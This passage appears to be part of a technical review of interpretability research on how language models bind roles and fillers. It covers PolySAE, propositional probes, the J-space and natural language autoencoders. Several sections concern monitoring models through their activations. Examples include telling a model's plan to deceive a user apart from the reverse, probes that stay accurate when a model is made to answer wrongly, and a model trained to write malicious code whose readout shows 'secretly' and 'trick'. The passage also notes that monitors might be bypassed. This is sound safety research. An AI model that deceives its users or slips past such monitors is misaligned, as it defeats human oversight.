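Unlike a trained dictionary, a constructed one can include an entry for a pair that never occurred in the data, provided that the network binds fillers and roles systematically. McCoy and colleagues fitted a tensor product to sentences in which "scientist" never appeared as the subject, and found that it still worked when "scientist" was the subject. Zhang and McCoy report a similar result in an exploratory experiment with held-out pairs. A close fit on familiar pairs could not replace these held-out tests. The results also suggest that a constructed dictionary could cover some of the rare combinations that an SAE would miss, though researchers must specify the roles and fillers beforehand.

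### Dictionaries with interactions

Another option is to let an SAE discover interactions for itself. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, kept the ordinary encoder, which turns an activation into a list of strengths z, and added products of those strengths to the decoder:

x̂ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢzⱼ C(uᵢ ⊙ uⱼ) + a similar term for triples

Here dᵢ is feature i's usual dictionary vector, uᵢ is a short vector describing how the feature interacts, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and C maps the result back to the activation space. Storing a separate vector for each pair of features would require a huge table. The method instead reuses each feature's short vector, of about 64 entries, across pairs, which adds only about 3% to the number of parameters for GPT-2 Small.

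The main example for PolySAE is "Starbucks". An ordinary SAE can give the company its own dictionary entry, or it can activate the features for "star" and "coffee", but those two features would also activate on a text that only mentioned both. PolySAE can keep the two general features and use their product to represent the company.

They trained it on GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Gemma-2-2B, with three types of SAE for each. F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, rose by about 8 points on average for classifiers that used a single entry to predict properties such as language, topic or sentiment. GPT-4o-mini rated how well 70,000 of the learned pair interactions matched a concept that combined their two features, and 8,550 scored above 0.9.

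However, reconstruction did not improve. Setting λ₂ and the coefficient for triples to zero gives an ordinary SAE, so the extra terms should reduce the error if products of features account for much of what ordinary SAEs miss. The error was lower in three of the twelve comparisons, the same in two and higher in seven. The differences were small, and training may not have found the best solution, but the result gives little support to the idea that these models use such products heavily.

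Koromilas and colleagues also argue that the interactions capture more than co-occurrence. Interaction strength had a correlation of 0.06 with how often the two features appeared together, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of an ordinary SAE's features. This comparison is somewhat lopsided, because covariance is calculated from joint activity and will almost inevitably correlate with co-occurrence, whereas interaction strength is calculated from the decoder's weights.

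The steering experiment added the dictionary vectors for two features to GPT-2's activations and tested whether the combined concept became a more likely next word. For a prompt about a controversial cross-border pipeline, adding PolySAE's vectors for "canada" and "oil" produced "Keystone XL", while the ordinary SAE's vectors produced "Trans Mountain pipeline". Over 27 concepts with 12 prompts each, PolySAE's vectors improved the target's rank in 71% of cases and beat the ordinary SAE's on 21 concepts. But the intervention added only dᵢ + dⱼ, without the interaction term. The experiment therefore shows that training with interactions usefully changes PolySAE's dictionary vectors, but it did not test whether the interaction vectors have the predicted effects.

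For relations, the more basic limitation is that uᵢ ⊙ uⱼ equals uⱼ ⊙ uᵢ, so "duck" and "capybara" interact in the same way whichever is on top. Making the interaction asymmetric would not solve this, because the decoder would still receive the same list z for both scenes and so would give the same output. The list itself must encode which feature belongs to which role.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) multiplies the entries of an activation x in pairs and reconstructs the resulting table, xxᵀ. Its dictionary describes which patterns occur together, whereas an ordinary SAE's describes which directions are active. If x encodes order, as Av_duck + Bv_capybara does, so does the table, because xxᵀ determines x up to its sign.

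Losing the sign is convenient when a model uses v and −v for one feature, since a single dictionary entry then covers both. It would be a problem for differences between tokens, because swapping "cats" and "chase" reverses the sign of their difference, and the bilinear autoencoder would represent both versions identically. The autoencoder could indicate that the words are related but not which one depends on the other.

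An SAE designed for additive matrix binding would keep a separate list of strengths for each role and share one dictionary D among them:

x̂ = b + Σ A_r D z_r, summing over the roles r

The columns of D would be the concept vectors, and each matrix A_r would map them to their echoes for role r. Each concept would then have one vector in D, however many roles it could fill. Training would have to find both the matrices and the concepts. The result would need testing on scenes with the roles reversed, since a flexible model might reconstruct activations well while assigning the roles arbitrarily.

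### Measuring what a dictionary misses

Reconstruction error is a poor guide to lost relations. An SAE might reproduce 99% of the variance and lose a small component that records who did what, or leave a large error that has nothing to do with relations. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) offers a more direct measure. It defines an object as a combination of features and considers how much a representation Z reveals about which objects O are present, beyond what the features F already explain. In the notation of information theory, this is

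I(O; Z | F)

Suppose a scene is equally likely to contain a red apple and a green pear or a green apple and a red pear. Both cases have the same features, so knowing the features leaves one bit of uncertainty about which fruit has which color. A representation with perfect binding provides that bit, which a bag of features lacks. Researchers can estimate how much of this information a representation contains by training probes to identify the objects and comparing the results with what the features alone allow.

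Researchers could use the same measure to compare a model's activations with an SAE's description of them. If a probe finds 0.9 bits in the activations and 0.2 in the SAE's active entries, the SAE has lost most of the binding information, or at least made it harder for that kind of probe to read. No published study seems to have made this comparison. The result would also depend on what counts as a feature. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* notes that an object under one choice of features can be a feature under another. If a dictionary has an entry for "red apple" and the experimenter includes it in F, the features alone distinguish the two scenes, and no binding information remains to measure.

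## Reading who did what to whom from activations

One reason to look for features is to monitor a model by reading its plans from its activations before it acts. A list of active concepts is not enough for this. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "the model plans to deceive the user" and "the user plans to deceive the model", which both contain the concepts model, user, plan and deceive. A monitor that listed only these concepts would raise the same alarm whether the model intended to deceive the user or had noticed that the user was trying to deceive it.

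### Propositional probes

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built a probe that outputs propositions. From the activations for "Greg lives in Peru. Laura lives in Italy", it should produce LivesIn(Greg, Peru) and LivesIn(Laura, Italy). It first identifies the names and attributes, then pairs them using binding IDs.

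The experiments used Tulu-2-13B, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2. Each text gave the country, occupation and favourite food of two people, which makes six propositions. The possible values were 60 names, 16 countries, 14 occupations and 41 foods, and each of these four domains had its own probe. The country probe's vector for "Peru" is the average activation of tokens that represent Peru, minus the average over all the countries. At a new token, the probe takes the dot product of the layer 20 activation with each country's vector. It returns the country with the highest dot product, or nothing if none reaches a threshold.

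Probing for the parts of propositions lets 131 vectors cover 60 × 71 = 4,260 possible propositions. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that probes trained on whole propositions are far from being able to find unanticipated ones, and that binding makes it possible to look for the concepts first and then combine them. The vocabulary is still fixed, so the method could not report that Greg moved to Brazil, because Brazil is not among the 16 countries.

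Pairing is harder, because the matching tags on a name and a country are different vectors. Feng and Steinhardt's earlier experiments could exchange tags but could not tell from two activations whether their tags matched. Feng and colleagues assumed that some matrix H makes

b_E(i)ᵀ H b_A(j)

large only when i = j, where b_E(i) is the tag on the i-th name and b_A(j) is the tag on the j-th country. To find H, they took a text with two pairs and moved the two names' tags to their midpoint, then did the same for the countries. With nothing left to distinguish the pairs, the model should give the right answer a probability of 0.5. They then considered adding a vector x to the first name and subtracting it from the second, and doing the same to the countries with a vector y.

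Changing only the names should not help, because the countries' tags are still identical, and changing only the countries fails for the same reason. The right answer becomes more likely only if x and y together make the correct pairs match. For small changes, its average probability is therefore roughly

F(x, y) ≈ 0.5 + c xᵀHy

where c is a constant. Differentiating F once with respect to x and once with respect to y gives H, up to scale. Feng and colleagues kept the 50 directions, out of 5,120, on which H acts most strongly. If the columns of U are these directions and the diagonal matrix S holds their strengths, the similarity between two tokens with activations z_s and z_t is

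d(s, t) = z_sᵀ U S² Uᵀ z_t

The reader assigns each attribute to the name with the highest similarity. It infers the predicate from the type of attribute, so a country always means LivesIn.

Swapping two people's activations within the 50 directions exchanged their countries, even in texts with three people, although Feng and colleagues had computed H from texts with two. The similarities also grouped tokens correctly in a sentence of the form "Greg and Laura live in Peru and Italy respectively", so they reflect more than sentence boundaries. "The former" and "the latter" had the same tags as the people they referred to. But with three people, the similarities did not clearly separate the second person from the third, so the reader may be too noisy for texts with more than two.

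### Accuracy when the model answers wrongly

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on sentences from a simple English template. For harder tests, GPT-3.5-turbo rewrote the facts as short stories and translated the stories into Spanish. For comparison, the researchers asked the model about each fact directly. Each cell in the table gives the share of texts for which all the propositions were right, then the Jaccard index. The index is the number of propositions in both the output and the correct set, divided by the number in either.

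| Test | Asking the model | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.97, 0.99 |
| Story | 0.93, 0.98 | 0.55, 0.90 |
| Spanish story | 0.40, 0.78 | 0.26, 0.78 |
| Template, "Always answer the opposite" | 0.07, 0.49 | 0.98, 0.99 |
| Story, "Always answer the opposite" | 0.04, 0.48 | 0.55, 0.90 |
| Spanish story, "Always answer the opposite" | 0.06, 0.51 | 0.24, 0.76 |
| Spanish story, model fine-tuned to answer wrongly | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.09, 0.68 |

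Most of the probes' errors on stories seem to come from failing to recognise words rather than from pairing them wrongly. The food probe found the right set of foods in only 58% of the Spanish stories. If the four domain probes' errors were independent, all four would be right in about 68% of the English stories and 35% of the Spanish ones, not far above the results for complete sets. Pairing is still essential. When 50 random directions replaced the binding directions, the Jaccard index on the template fell to 0.33, the score for three right pairs and three wrong ones. The transfer to stories and Spanish is slightly less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose the probes' thresholds using separate examples of both.

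The last four rows provide the main argument for reading activations. An instruction to answer the opposite made the model's answers highly inaccurate but barely affected the probes. Fine-tuning the model to answer wrongly in Spanish affected the probes more, but they still recovered most of the propositions. These tests are fairly favourable to the probes, because a model has to represent the right answer to give its opposite.

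A third experiment examined gender bias. The texts stated the genders of people in stereotypically male or female occupations, sometimes against the stereotype. The probe checked whether the token for an occupation was more similar to "male" or "female". The probe was significantly less biased than the model's answers, but still biased. Feng and colleagues infer that bias affects both how the model binds the information and how it answers questions. If the model has already bound an occupation to the wrong gender, even a perfect probe would report the error as the model's belief.

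### Roles and changing facts

A probe can infer the predicate from the type of attribute because a person and a country cannot swap roles. In "Alice taught Bob", however, both items are names, so either could be the teacher. The similarity d(s, t) equals d(t, s), so it could show that Alice and Bob belong together but not who taught whom. This kind of probe would have the same difficulty with relations between a model and a user. Feng and colleagues say that future probes should cover roles and changes of state.

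Dai and colleagues' grid, which indexes relations as well as entities, would fill part of the gap. It could distinguish the city where someone was born from the city where they live, which a propositional probe that treats every city as a home could not. But the grid's entities and attributes are still different types of thing, so it does not test reversals, such as Alice teaching Bob versus Bob teaching Alice.

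Changes of state are also difficult to read because the model may not hold a complete, updated state. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-70B to read which of 100 objects were in each box after a series of operations. The probes did not find the complete state at the final token. If models wait for a question before working out the effect of a swap, as Oh and Demberg argue, a reader that paired boxes and objects by their original tags would report the contents from before the swap.

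### The J-space

Another approach uses the model's own vocabulary, so nobody has to choose a list of concepts in advance. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculated how a small change to an activation h at layer ℓ affects the final layer, at the same token and later ones. They averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

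J_ℓ = mean(∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ)

Hernandez and colleagues had used the same kind of derivative to approximate a single relation. Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives a vector for each token in the vocabulary. Adding the vector for "trick" to an activation makes the model more likely, on average, to produce "trick" now or later. The J-space is the set of activations that are weighted sums of a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights.

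In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of the variance, but it strongly influenced which concepts the model reported. In a model trained to write malicious code, the J-space readout included "secretly" and "trick". Gurnee and colleagues suggest using such readouts to flag transcripts for review, but do not consider them sufficient for monitoring, because a well-practised behaviour might bypass the J-space.

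The readout is a list of words, so it does not show whether the J-space also encodes roles. Anthropic's summary of the work reports that a model prevented from using its J-space still produced correct grammar. Since grammar largely determines who did what to whom, the model may well encode roles outside the J-space.

### Testing the J-space for roles

Dawlah and colleagues tested this in Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. They generated 2,400 sentences from three pairs of people (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger), varying each person's role and position. After each sentence, they asked a question such as "Who treated someone?" and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers. This example uses a doctor and a lawyer, and the last column is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "doctor" to that of "lawyer".

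| Sentence | Doctor's role | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | Agent | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | Agent | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | Patient | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | Patient | −2.38 |

The agent is the person who acts and the patient is the person acted on. The sign depends on the doctor's role, regardless of where "doctor" appears in the sentence.

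Dawlah and colleagues then used linear probes to read the role from the activation at the end of the sentence, about three quarters of the way through the model's layers. The probes' input was the full residual stream, its J-space part (the best approximation using 16 token vectors), the remainder, or a projection onto 16 random directions. Chance performance is 0.50.

| Model | Full residual stream | Everything outside the J-space part | 16 random directions | J-space part |
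|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.989 | 0.984 | 0.643 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.975 | 0.949 | 0.589 | 0.573 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.978 | 0.974 | 0.590 | 0.574 |

Removing the J-space part hardly affected the probes, while the J-space part alone was slightly less useful than random directions. More flexible probes gave the same ranking.

The scores above 0.9 come from probes trained and tested on the same pair of people. When Dawlah and colleagues trained a probe on two pairs and tested it on the third, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell below chance for every source, to 0.283 for the full residual stream. A probe can therefore identify the doctor's role very accurately without learning a general direction for "agent".

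This failure does not show that binding is unsystematic. Suppose the final token contains an additive matrix binding, with A for agents and B for patients. The two possible arrangements of doctor and nurse differ by

(Av_doctor + Bv_nurse) − (Av_nurse + Bv_doctor) = (A − B)(v_doctor − v_nurse)

For driver and passenger, the difference is (A − B)(v_driver − v_passenger). A probe that has learned the first difference won't necessarily work on the second, even though both come from the same matrices. But that would give accuracy near 0.50, and Dawlah and colleagues attribute the much lower score to the probing setup.

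A person's own token is a better place to look for a general role direction, because it could hold a mark for "agent" that doesn't depend on who else is in the sentence. Probes there did transfer to new pairs, with accuracies of 0.594 to 0.644 for the full residual stream and 0.510 to 0.524 for the J-space part. A left-to-right model computes the same activation for "doctor" in "The doctor treated" and "The doctor was treated", because it has not yet reached the verb. If the same holds whenever the person comes first, no probe could average more than about 0.75. The scores are noisy. In Qwen, the 16 random directions scored 0.713, above the full stream's 0.594, although they cannot contain information that the full stream lacks.

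The order of the sentence and the question may also matter. The question about roles came after the sentence, so the model computed the activations before it had any sign that roles would be important. Gurnee and colleagues found that a preceding question affects what enters the J-space. In one example, "past" appeared in the readout of a passage only if a question about when the events took place came first, although the model continued the passage in the right tense either way. Dawlah and colleagues' results therefore show that the J-space carried little role information by default. Putting the question first would test whether it can carry more.

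### Steering and ablation

Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change the roles by adding a vector to the activations. The main version used the direction that most increased the score for one person's name relative to the other's when the model answered the role question. This shifted the answers as intended in both Gemma models. But a general preference for saying "doctor" would cause the same shift, so they also measured the gap between sentences where the doctor acts and those where the doctor is acted on.

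In the doctor and lawyer example, the average log ratio is 8.56 for the agent sentences and −1.69 for the patient sentences, a gap of 10.25. An edit that adds 1 to all four values makes "doctor" more likely without changing the gap. Dawlah and colleagues expected an edit that affected binding to narrow the gap. The strongest edit in Gemma-3-27B-IT instead widened it by 0.18 on average, while a control vector for someone who was not in the sentence widened it by 0.22. In all three models, the effect on the gap was indistinguishable from that of such controls.

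The method may have been unable to detect binding. To check their editing tools, Dawlah and colleagues swapped the J-space components for two people, such as doctor and nurse. They required the swap to raise the probability of the other person's name by at least 0.05, but it rose by less than 0.005 in every model. They acknowledge that the edits may have been too weak. The gap is also a poor test for a linear role direction. If a model represented agents as +r and patients as −r and read the answer linearly, adding r would raise all the log ratios equally and leave the gap unchanged. Replacing an activation with one from the role-reversed sentence, which they propose as a follow-up, would avoid this problem.

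In their last experiment, they removed the part of each activation that lay along its ten most active J-space vectors. They compared how much this hurt the model's performance on questions about roles and on questions about which person matched a professional description. The deficit in the table is the fraction of the model's margin lost on the role questions minus the fraction lost on the description questions. These results are for edits at the person's own token.

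| Model | Role accuracy before | Role accuracy after | Deficit | Deficit with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.790 | 0.768 | 0.014 | −0.009 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.883 | 0.736 | 0.273 | 0.101 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.990 | 0.740 | 0.275 | 0.006 |

At the end of the sentence, the same edit had almost no effect in any model. Dawlah and colleagues count only Gemma-3-27B-IT as a positive result, and two other versions of the J-space vectors produced similar deficits in that model. Gemma-3-12B had almost the same deficit, but its two kinds of question differed in difficulty before the edit, so the comparison failed a condition they had set in advance. It would be fairer to call that result inconclusive than to count it as no damage. Gemma-3-27B-IT was the only instruction-tuned model and is larger than the other Gemma, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

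The damage does not necessarily mean that the J-space encodes the roles. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, the most active vectors included those for "Passive", "noun" and "pronoun". Removing "Passive" might make it harder to work out who acted, even if that vector does not identify the agent. Comparing the damage on active and passive sentences could help test this.

### Readouts in full sentences

A readout in sentences could at least express the difference between the two deception plans. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together, one to describe an activation in writing and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewarded descriptions that allowed close reconstruction, and the finished systems explained 60–80% of the variance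 in the activations.

These descriptions can contain relations. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English message, the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. They can also get details wrong. For example, a description of a text about a historical dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors usually fit the theme of the text, but a sentence with its agent and patient reversed would also fit the theme.

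The training objective may do little to prevent descriptions from reversing roles. If roles account for only a small part of an activation's variance, a description that reverses them could still give a good reconstruction. The model that writes the descriptions has also learned which events are typical, so it could produce "the doctor treated the lawyer" without reading the roles from the activation.

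Dawlah and colleagues suggest a comparison with natural language autoencoders on Gemma-3-27B-IT as future work. Their reversible sentences would suit this test. Researchers could check whether the descriptions name the right agent, then swap the two people in each description and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. They could also add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description and used the difference to try to change the poem's ending, which worked about half the time. For roles, the edit would have to change the model's answer about who treated whom.
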